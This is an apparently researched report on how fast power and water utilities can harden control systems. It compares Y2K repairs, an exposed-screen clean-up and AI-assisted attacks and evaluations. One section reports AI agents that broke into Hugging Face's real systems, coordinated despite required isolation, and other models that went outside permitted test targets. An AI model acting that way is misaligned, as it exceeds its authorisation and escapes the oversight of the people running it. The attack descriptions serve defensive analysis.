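Many older programs stored a year as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. A power station's controls might then log the wrong date, or they might lock up and stop the generator. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) warned that nearly all the SCADA systems on the grid used components that might have the fault.

In May 1998, the Department of Energy asked NERC to find out whether the electricity industry would be ready for the year 2000 date change. NERC was then a voluntary body, and its cybersecurity standards would not become mandatory for another decade. NERC told companies to finish repairs and tests by 31 May 1999 and to declare their critical systems ready by 30 June, which left six months for rehearsals and unexpected problems. Nearly 200 organisations that owned or ran the high-voltage grid reported their progress every month, and trade associations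 surveyed about 3,000 local distributors.

The table shows the industry's progress. The 1998 figures come from a NERC report that the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999) reprinted, and the February figure comes from industry testimony to the same committee. The last two figures are from IndustryWeek's *Electric Utility Industry Ready For 2000, Says Y2K Report* and NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999).

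| Date | Repair and testing complete |
|---|---|
| August 1998 | 28% |
| November 1998 | 44% |
| February 1999 | Nearly 60% |
| End of March 1999 | Over 75% |
| Early August 1999 | Over 99% of critical elements ready |

The pace rose from about 5 percentage points per month before November to nearly 8 over the winter, even though 46% of the large power organisations had said in November that they expected to miss the June date.

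The companies supplied the data themselves, and GAO did not check it. The record is weakest for small utilities. Almost all local distributors took part in the surveys in some way, but according to GAO about 73% of the municipal ones did not report how ready they were. The 99% also counts pieces of equipment rather than whole plants. GAO told Congress that in September 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported only 75 of 103 reactors as fully ready, though all 103 had fixed any problem that could affect a safe shutdown.

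The new year was a better test than the surveys. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of computer problems worldwide, but none caused serious disruption. Countries that had prepared much less also had little trouble, so this doesn't prove that the repairs prevented serious disruption. Some of these countries had made quick repairs in the last two months of 1999, using what earlier starters had learned. Others had turned their computers' clocks back or switched to manual operation.

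### Mostly a job of checking

Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, estimated that the country as a whole spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, or $365 per resident. An industry representative told the Senate that individual power companies were spending up to $100 million, and sometimes more.

Much of the effort went into finding the faulty devices. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, an earlier report by the Senate special committee, explains that few of the small computers built into power equipment would have the fault, but engineers had to test each one to find out which ones did. NERC later found date problems in fewer than 3% of critical components, and most of those only displayed a wrong date.

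The standard of repair was also modest. NERC asked for equipment to be "Ready", meaning suitable for continued use, even if it didn't handle every date correctly. A protection relay that tripped properly but logged the wrong year could pass. Some owners set a power station's clock back 28 years. Weekdays and leap years from 1972 on match those from 2000 on, so only the displayed year was wrong.

Engineers could also check their work before the deadline by setting a device's clock forward. They did this with more than 40 generating units that were producing power at the time. None of the fully repaired units stopped because of a date fault.

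### Moving an outage

Companies that expected to miss the June date said they were mainly waiting for the next planned outage or for parts and software from a vendor. Both kinds of waiting also delay security patches, and both persisted even though everyone knew about the deadline.

Some owners shut down plants earlier to finish repairs before the Year 2000 deadline. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had planned to repair five fossil-fuel plants, which provided about 26% of its capacity, during their next outages in November and December 1999. Any delay would have left them unrepaired at the new year. After GAO raised the risk, TVA worked out the extra cost and moved the outages of three plants, including the two largest, to June. Outage schedules are partly a financial decision. NERC described another company that kept its September outage because an earlier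 one would have cost a lot and the grid could manage without that unit in early January.

Replacing systems was harder to speed up. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams, expected seven of its 59 hydroelectric plants to miss the June date the whole country was working to, because it was replacing their SCADA systems. The new systems were part of a larger modernisation that also covered gates, valves and flood monitoring.

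### Four hundred water screens

*Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, from the search-engine company Censys, describes a much smaller and quicker clean-up. In October 2024, Censys researchers noticed a group of web servers whose digital certificates contained the word "SCADA". The servers' pages named the product, its owner and a location, and several included "WTP", short for water treatment plant. A status page on each server led to its operator screen, and the researchers used screenshots to confirm that they had found hundreds of US water facilities.

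All of them used the same HMI software, with different settings:

| Setting | Screens | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Login required | 95 | Neither view nor control |
| Read-only | 264 | View the screen and alarms |
| No login | 40 | View and control the equipment |

Censys wrote to the software's manufacturer instead of the utilities because, after earlier attempts to notify owners of exposed systems, it expected little from contacting them. The manufacturer replied politely but promised nothing definite. On 8 October Censys also sent the EPA a list of the screens, with each one's internet address, likely location and setting. The EPA gave priority to the 304 screens that anyone could view or control, brought in its regional offices and contacted the manufacturer, which then began helping its customers.

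By mid-November, owners had taken 58% of the 304 screens off the public internet. In May 2025, Censys found fewer than 20 still open. It searched for the certificate each time instead of rechecking the old addresses, because a screen that had moved to a new address would otherwise have looked fixed.

The EPA also reported that 24% of the listed systems had protections in place after nine days. But the 95 screens that already required a login made up the same share of the list, so if the EPA counted them, owners may have done very little in those nine days.

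The mid-November figure implies that the number of remaining screens was halving about once a month. At that rate, only about two would have been left by mid-May. Censys reports fewer than 20, which probably means the high teens, so the last owners acted more slowly than the first. The overall pace was still much faster than the patching that Wang and colleagues measured, in which owners had patched fewer than 30% of exposed devices after 60 days.

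### Why did the owners of the screens act?

The EPA could not force the utilities to act. It had withdrawn its memorandum on cybersecurity inspections a year earlier. There was no public deadline, and Censys mentions no lawsuits or grants.

The EPA did have a list that showed where to find each problem. With a general warning, an operator has to work out whether it applies. For example, EPA and CISA (2024) told all water utilities in a December fact sheet that intruders could use exposed screens to view distribution maps and security settings, and to disrupt treatment. A utility that doesn't know about its own modem could agree with that advice and still not act on it. The federal warning of April 2026 about exposed controllers had the same weakness.

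The request also came from the EPA, an agency the utilities already dealt with. The manufacturer's attitude changed after the EPA contacted it, which suggests that this mattered, although the manufacturer might have helped its customers anyway. A single manufacturer could work out a solution once and repeat it with every customer. The fix probably took little work, because the software already had a login setting that 95 owners were using. Removing the malicious programs left by the 2023 attacks on Unitronics controllers has taken much longer.

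The water clean-up was small, however. Even if each of the 304 screens belonged to a different community water system, they would cover only about 0.6% of those systems. The researchers could identify the owners because the software displayed the owners' names. Most exposed PLCs display much less information, and Censys notes that a device answering in an industrial protocol may be a hobby project.

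### Why did the power companies act?

Everyone knew when the date fault would occur, and no regulator or lobbyist could postpone it, so it was hard for managers to put off the work. The fixed date also made NERC's earlier June target credible, because a company that missed that target could see how little time it had left.

Senior managers took charge. In the November 1998 survey, 90% of the large power organisations said that their programme reported to a vice president or higher. NERC planned to contact the chief executives of companies that fell behind. The Senate special committee considered this shift of responsibility from technical staff to top management crucial, but it may overstate the shift's importance, since it credits its own letters with helping to cause it.

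NERC published the names of the organisations that took part but promised not to link them to their answers, which gave companies less reason to hide problems. In August 1999 it published a list of 251 organisations that were ready for Y2K, some with limited exceptions. A company missing from that list would have had to explain its absence to its customers.

In October 1998, Congress limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their readiness, so a manufacturer could warn customers about a faulty relay with less fear of being sued over the warning. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix problems instead of going to court.

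Power companies could also afford the work. Brown and Campbell argue that a regulated company that can pass its costs on to customers, and whose failure would badly disrupt others, has a strong incentive to find and fix every fault, while a company in a competitive market is more likely to accept some risk of failure. By this reasoning, a regulator who wants faster hardening should tell utilities early which costs they may recover through their prices.

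### How far does a date fault resemble an attacker?

Repairing 99% of vulnerable equipment protects much better against a date fault than against an attacker, because an attacker can search for the equipment its owner missed. Suppose a power company has 1,000 vulnerable substation devices and repairs 990 of them. On 1 January 2000, the other ten might fail, but they are scattered at random and most would probably just display a wrong date. An attacker could look for those ten, choose the one whose failure would do the most damage and wait for the coldest night of the year to attack it.

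Passing a security test also gives less assurance than passing a date test did. An engineer who ran a relay's clock past midnight on 31 December 1999 and saw it keep working could be fairly confident that it would work on the real date. Passing a penetration test shows only that one team failed to get in with the methods it tried. Researchers will also find new flaws next year, whereas most of the work on the date fault was finished once the date had passed.

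Extra staff stood by over the new year weekend, ready to run equipment by hand. Utilities can keep extra staff on standby for a few days, but not for years in case of an attack.

Hurrying can weaken security. The Senate special committee noted that companies had suddenly given outside contractors access to systems that only trusted employees used to handle. A rushed programme to replace controllers would also involve many contractors, and each would need access to the control network.

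The year 2000 repair is therefore good evidence of how quickly an industry can inspect its equipment and fix a known fault, but only weak evidence of how quickly it could become secure.

### Do the same conditions hold for new controllers and redesigned networks?

| Condition | Year 2000 repair | Water screens | Replacing controllers | Redesigning networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline nobody can postpone | Yes | No | No | No |
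| List of what to fix | Nearly complete in six months | Yes | Often incomplete | Often incomplete |
| Little new hardware | Mostly | Probably | No | Sometimes |
| Simple test of the result | Yes | Yes | Fairly simple | Only for internet exposure |
| Help with the cost or work | From customers' bills | From the manufacturer | Varies | Varies |

The missing lists are probably the easiest obstacle to remove. By November 1998, six months after the Department of Energy's request, the large power organisations had completed an average of 96% of their inventories. Utilities have more digital equipment now, and dividing a network also requires knowing which devices communicate with each other. Still, a large utility with no list of its controllers or remote connections could probably make a good one in less than a year if its managers insisted.

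A firm deadline is harder to recreate, because companies can ask regulators for more time and often expect to get it. Attacks don't reliably create the same urgency either. One Ukrainian organisation was still running unsupported control software almost seven years after the country's first blackout caused by a cyberattack.

The main difference for controllers is the need to replace hardware. If half of a utility's 1,000 controllers accept commands from anyone and can't run authentication, the utility has to replace 500 devices, compared with fewer than 30 repairs for the date fault. Each replacement may need rewiring, a converted program and an outage. Vendors would also be a bottleneck. In 1998, some makers of power station control systems were already short of staff for testing and repairs, and orders for new equipment from every utility at once would strain them much more. A utility can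 pay to have an outage sooner, as TVA showed, but moving it from November to June doesn't help if the new controllers arrive in September.

Redesigning a network takes longer than the two fast cases but less time than a full replacement. Closing an exposed connection resembles the water clean-up, because an outsider can find the problem, tell the owner and scan again to check the fix. Firewalls and buffer networks inside a plant take longer, and outsiders can't check them with a scan. A utility that wants results within weeks should start with its internet connections and schedule the internal barriers for its next outages.

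## What can AI systems do against control systems now?

In 2026, attackers used AI to write scripts that read and change data in Siemens controllers, and an AI model found a possible route into a Mexican water utility's control network. Nobody has publicly shown that AI caused any of that year's physical disruption. AI models have gone further in tests, where one completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system and two others broke into a well-protected simulated company network without human help.

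### Scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI to build tools for attacking Siemens S7 controllers, a family that includes the S7-300 that Stuxnet reprogrammed. According to the agencies, the hackers find exposed controllers through search services such as Censys, then run AI-written scripts built around Snap7, a free software library for exchanging data with S7 controllers.

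The scripts are disguised as monitoring software. A real monitoring tool at the town's pumping station would read and display the tank level. The same library can also write to the controller's memory, so a script that looks like a monitor could change the set point. The agencies list all the main S7 models as targets, including safety versions of the S7-1500.

The agencies observed the hackers reading and writing data in controllers. They infer that the hackers are probably practising on particular models and studying particular sites to disrupt them later. The advisory doesn't name the hackers, say how many controllers they reached or report any damage. As 1898 & Co.'s *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers* points out, it also doesn't name any new vulnerability.

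The agencies write that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. A competent programmer could have written a similar script from the same public library. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers use AI against controllers, but it provides little evidence of how much the AI helps them.

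It also doesn't show that AI played a part in the July 2026 attacks on US water systems. Sabin writes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) that the device in the advisory played a key role in those attacks, but the FBI and EPA's alert about them named two Rockwell controllers. Nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The same is true of an attack that shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

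### A failed attempt at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign, which gave investigators an unusually direct view of the attacker's tools. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, for its study of the break-in at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

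According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and improve the tools, and used GPT models to process the collected data and produce reports in Spanish.

The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control systems and the office. Within hours of getting access to the network, Claude had identified the server as a probable link to the control systems and an important target. The attacker had given Claude no background on control systems and had not set out to attack any.

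The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network. Dragos doesn't say why the passwords failed, but the gateway's password may have been neither a default nor easy to guess.

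Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for stealing passwords, searching databases and moving between computers. The modules all used publicly known techniques. A second program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a polished one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, though nobody tried the same intrusion without AI for comparison.

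Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to control systems. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because Dragos sells protection for such systems and would have more to gain from an alarming finding.

An AI model makes a thief looking for personal data more likely to notice an industrial gateway. Before this case, a utility might have hoped that such a thief would overlook the gateway or not know what it was.

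### How far do models get in simulated attacks?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete a chain of steps. *The Last Ones* simulates a company network with about 20 computers and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

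The table gives the results on *The Last Ones* from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. The last two models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

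| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

In April, no model could complete *Cooling Tower*. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that simulates office IT, so the test barely measured its skill with control systems. The later version of the model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Still, the result shows that a model can get through both the office and the industrial parts of a simulated attack on its own.

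Many controllers are insecure by design, so an intruder who reaches one may have no further defenses to break. This may explain why the office part was the obstacle.

These two ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended site. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI has built in a route to the end. The ranges have no security software and no staff watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the model can keep trying after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. At a real plant, the first failure might alert someone who then closes the route.

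AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder range that removes one of these advantages. The network has stronger security and no planted attack route. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. Zero Energy is a company network rather than a power plant, despite its name (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

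Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. That matters for a utility that relies on its office network to shield its pumps, since many attacks on control systems begin there.

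Some older evidence shows how models perform when defenders can notice them. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading AI systems missed hidden ways in, gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, triggered decoys and left warning signs. It concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The Zero Energy results suggest that newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses, but do not suggest that they have become harder to detect.

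### A test with real controllers

Booz Allen, a US consulting company that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models in conditions closer to those in a plant. Its laboratory network had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a factory. The testers told the models only where each part of the network began and ended. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last test one model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

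In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from the outer barrier to acting inside the control zone. Another model edited the wrong copy of an operator screen and saw no change on the displays, then found the right copy and took over the control room's screens. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open, already authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified.

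Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way. As in Mexico, they mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary protocols.

Booz Allen chose the objectives and ran the test itself. The models met each objective, but that doesn't show how often they would succeed, and they needed a person's approval before any physical action. The test is still the best public evidence that current models can work with real industrial equipment. They had to identify that equipment without engineering documents.

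### How quickly are the models improving?

AISI measures progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. If the faster trend held, a plant that can patch only during an annual outage would face attackers whose models could complete tasks almost six times as long as at the previous outage.

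Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are now too easy to settle the question. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Other measurements give similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

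None of these trends measures skill with control systems. AISI's tasks test abilities such as analysing compiled programs and attacking websites, which help an intruder get through an office network. No one knows how fast models are improving at the industrial part of an attack, because *Cooling Tower* is the only repeated measurement of it.

### When do these abilities become available to everyone?

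The company behind a closed model can monitor its users and ban those who attack a utility. But an attacker can run a private copy of an open-weight model, and can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

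Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits this estimate. It averaged 17 steps on *The Last Ones*, close to the 16 achieved by Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. But UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, those models achieved full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

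AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made starting in April 2026. The gap between open and closed models may also be wider on industrial targets. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model (Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*). Frenos did not name the models, so its figures can't be converted into a lag in months.

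### Attacks that nobody requested

In all the attacks described so far, a person wanted the AI to break in. But in July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they had coordinated through a message board although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

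In a smaller case, AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that models had gone outside the permitted targets during a routine test that began on 25 July. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The test took place in controlled ranges, and the instructions had listed which networks were in scope.

These cases are evidence that models can attack computer systems without anyone asking them to, but they don't show that a model would attack a pump. They do mean a utility can't judge its risk only by asking who might want to harm it. An exposed PLC that accepts commands from anyone would also accept them from an AI agent that came across it while pursuing some other goal.

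### Does it matter that the methods are old?

The evidence largely supports the view that AI changes little because it mostly exploits weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix. The Siemens scripts work only if the attacker can reach the controller, and the attempt in Mexico apparently failed because of a password. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers more speed and reach but doesn't remove the old problems of exposed equipment and difficult patching.

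But many small utilities have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time. Markus Mueller, now at the security company Nozomi Networks, told Sabin that attackers used to have to obtain a controller or study its manuals before targeting it. Dodson and colleagues gave the cost of test equipment as one reason criminals left controllers alone in 2020. AI removes some of that work and expense. AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so one run against each of 100 networks would cost about $4,600. Most of those runs would probably fail, but the attacker would need no specialists and could launch them all at once.

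Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to respond. If a model can get from the outer barrier to the controllers in 16 minutes, a utility that checks its alarms every morning will find out only after a pump has stopped. The difference between 16 minutes and two days matters less for a large power company with staff watching around the clock, provided their monitoring covers the control network.

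Researchers have seen similar time savings when defenders use AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude recreate attacks on a working model of a water treatment plant, and estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks (Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*). The researchers gave Claude ready-made tools for acting on the network, so an attacker without them would probably need longer.

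The speed and scale of AI attacks therefore change the threat mainly for small utilities with known weaknesses. They do not make an isolated controller easier to reach, but they give an owner who planned to disconnect an exposed controller next year a stronger reason to do it this week.

### What an attacker still has to know about the plant

An attacker can stop a pump with little knowledge of how a water system works, as the July attacks showed. Causing a particular kind of damage is harder, because the attacker has to predict how the physical process and its operators will react.

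Suppose an attacker wants to cut off a town's water by switching off the pump that fills its tank. If the tank holds 500 cubic metres and the town uses 50 an hour, it takes ten hours to empty. The attacker has to hide the falling level from the operators during that time, and a separate alarm wired directly to the tank may still alert them. The attacker may also find the number 4.2 in the controller's memory with nothing to show whether it is a water level in metres or a dose of chlorine. Some of what the attacker needs to know, such as which valve a worker closed by hand last week, may not be on any computer.

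Frenos found that models made mistakes at this stage, sometimes leaving out critical operational steps or assuming access they didn't have, even though the researchers had supplied the information about each target. The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans but only 576 simulated runs. It didn't test whether a model could carry out a plan on real equipment, so a plan that looks workable may still fail at a plant.

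An attacker can't easily practise on the target either, because a failed experiment on a working pump may alert the operators. This is why Stuxnet's developers needed copies of the industrial hardware. AI might help attackers by building simulations or interpreting stolen engineering documents, and the model in Booz Allen's laboratory worked out unaided that one device was a protection relay critical to safety. But predicting what will happen to a transformer when the relay fails to act is much harder than recognising the relay, and no public test has yet measured whether models can make that prediction.

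## Which steps of hardening can AI speed up?

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, and it can draft many of the fixes. It does much less to shorten the wait for a planned outage or the time needed to rewire a control cabinet or find money and staff. At many plants, these slower steps determine how soon a patch protects the equipment.

### What a tenfold speed-up would gain

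Suppose a plant takes an average of 180 days to install a patch after its release, with 90 days spent on approval and testing and 90 days spent waiting for an outage. If AI made approval and testing ten times faster, they would take 9 days, and the whole process would take 99 days, or about 1.8 times as fast. Even if approval and testing took no time, the process would be only twice as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If w is the share of the time spent waiting and AI makes everything else k times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k). Here w is 0.5 and k is 10.

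The gain is also uneven. An average wait of 90 days means the plant has an outage every 180 days. If testing takes 90 days, a patch released 60 days before an outage isn't ready in time, so the plant installs it at the next outage, 240 days after release. If testing takes nine days, the plant installs it 60 days after release. But a patch released 120 days before an outage waits 120 days either way. If releases are spread evenly, the plant installs 45% of patches 180 days sooner and the other 55% no sooner.

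| Change | Average days from release to installation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | – |
| Outages twice as often | 135 | 1.3 times |
| Approval and testing ten times faster | 99 | 1.8 times |
| Both of these | 54 | 3.3 times |
| Patching without an outage | 90 | 2 times |
| Patching without an outage, and faster approval and testing | 9 | 20 times |

A plant manager who buys AI tools for testing would gain much more from them if the plant could also stop its process more often, or install patches without stopping it.

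The next table sorts the steps of hardening by what AI could do for each. The sorting rests on judgement, because few steps have measured results from working plants.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Searching the code | Confirming each finding |
| Writing patches | Drafting the correction | The vendor's review and release |
| Testing patches | Building and running simulations | Trials on the plant's own equipment |
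| Inventory | Matching devices to advisories | Collecting the data on site |
| Firewall rules | Finding routes that the rules leave open | Checking that a change won't stop the process |
| Planned outages | Very little | Waiting until the plant can stop |
| New hardware | Converting old programs | Manufacture, rewiring and testing |
| Safety certification | Preparing documents | The certifier's own judgement |
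| Hiring and budgets | Some monitoring work | Training people and raising money |

### Early access for defenders

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model then too capable at hacking for general release, to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is more than four times the number of flaws covered by all the 2025 advisories on industrial control systems.

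Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. They come from more than 15 countries and from sectors including power and water, and many are vendors whose software other organisations rely on. Anthropic also offers trusted security teams the tools it built for the first partners, and sells a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches.

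How much of this reaches control systems is unclear. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries. Dragos has joined the project and is testing its own monitoring products. Its chief technology officer, Lavender, points out in *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on office IT. Neither company's announcement gives the number of flaws the model has found in industrial products. Plants should still benefit from fixes to the ordinary office software they also use.

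The head start may be short. Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. In that time, a plant with an outage every 180 days gets one or two chances to install anything, and a plant with one outage a year gets at most one.

### From a flaw to a patch

Many partners in the programme use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the model finds. By its own count, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects as of 22 May and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

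In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws have patches, which he finds odd, and that Anthropic asks readers to trust its figures without the details. The second complaint is fair, since outsiders can't check how serious the flaws are. The low share of patches is less strange, because the programme was under two months old and volunteers who maintain open-source software have to confirm each report before they change anything. A later count would show whether they are catching up.

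For a PLC the delay could be longer, because usually only the manufacturer has the source code. Even an owner with an excellent AI model would then have to wait for the manufacturer to rewrite the firmware.

AI may help more with testing. Claude greatly sped up recreating attacks on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's model water plant, so engineers could probably test patches on such models faster too. But tests on a model plant reveal only the failures it can reproduce. If a valve in the real plant sticks in cold weather, engineers may find out how the new firmware handles it only after installation.

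Companies with many sites install a patch at a few of them first and watch for trouble. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group, warned in November that the volume of upgrades now under way makes careful testing and staged rollouts especially important, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. If a utility watches its first five pumping stations for two weeks before patching the rest, a faster AI model doesn't shorten that wait.

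### Knowing what is on the network

AI may help less with an inventory than it seems, because much of the work is collecting data. US civilian agencies had to list their networked control equipment and other connected devices by September 2024. Two years later, GAO found that only seven of the 22 agencies it reviewed had finished, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. Before the year 2000, power companies nearly finished their inventories in six months without AI, so the agencies' delay probably has more to do with priorities than with technology.

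Martin Riley, chief technology officer of the security company Bridewell, says the largest challenge for industrial operators is knowing what equipment they have. In Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, he says engineers can explain exactly how a safety system works but can't say how many devices connect to it. Operators need tools that can monitor the network without disturbing it, and most lack the budget for them. After that, he says, "it just becomes a data challenge."

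AI can still do part of the work. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, by Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger of the industrial security company infraone (2026), advises plants to check their PLC programs for unrecorded connections. A language model could do this quickly once an engineer has copied the programs from the controllers, and it could also compare the finished list with each week's advisories. It wouldn't find a PLC that sits in a locked cabinet and is wired to a modem nobody knows about.

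AI should also be suited to reviewing firewall rules, because the rules are text and the task is to find which routes they leave open. A utility could use a model to find gateways with open connections to its controllers, like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory, before an intruder does. An engineer would then have to find out what uses each connection, because closing the wrong one could stop a pump.

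So far, plants have used AI mostly to watch their networks. In a July survey, 33.8% of respondents used it to detect threats and 31.5% to monitor traffic, while 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions (Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026)). Two security companies that sell to these plants sponsored the survey. Monitoring can help plants respond to an intruder faster, but it doesn't close the route the intruder used.

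### Patching a controller while it runs

Hotpatching is meant to avoid the outage by changing a program in the controller's memory without a restart. Rajput and colleagues built ICSPatch, a research prototype, to do this for the program that controls the plant's process.

Suppose the program at the pumping station copies a message into a 20-byte space without checking its length. A longer message overwrites the memory next to it and can crash the PLC. An engineer reproduces the crash on a spare PLC and copies that PLC's memory. ICSPatch runs the copy in a simulator and traces the harmful value back to the point where the program passes it on. ICSPatch then writes a short length check into unused memory on the working PLC and changes one instruction so the program runs the check first. Changing that instruction takes less than a microsecond, so the pump keeps running.

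ICSPatch located the flaw in all 44 test programs, 24 of which Rajput and colleagues wrote themselves. They used two controllers, both made by Wago, and also tried the method on a model desalination plant with a real PLC.

The tool needs administrator access to the controller and an input that triggers the flaw, and it recognises only certain kinds of flaw. It can check that a patch is safe, for example that it doesn't send the program into an endless loop, but not that it is correct. Process engineers still have to test for that on a spare PLC. An attacker who can reprogram the controller can also remove the patch.

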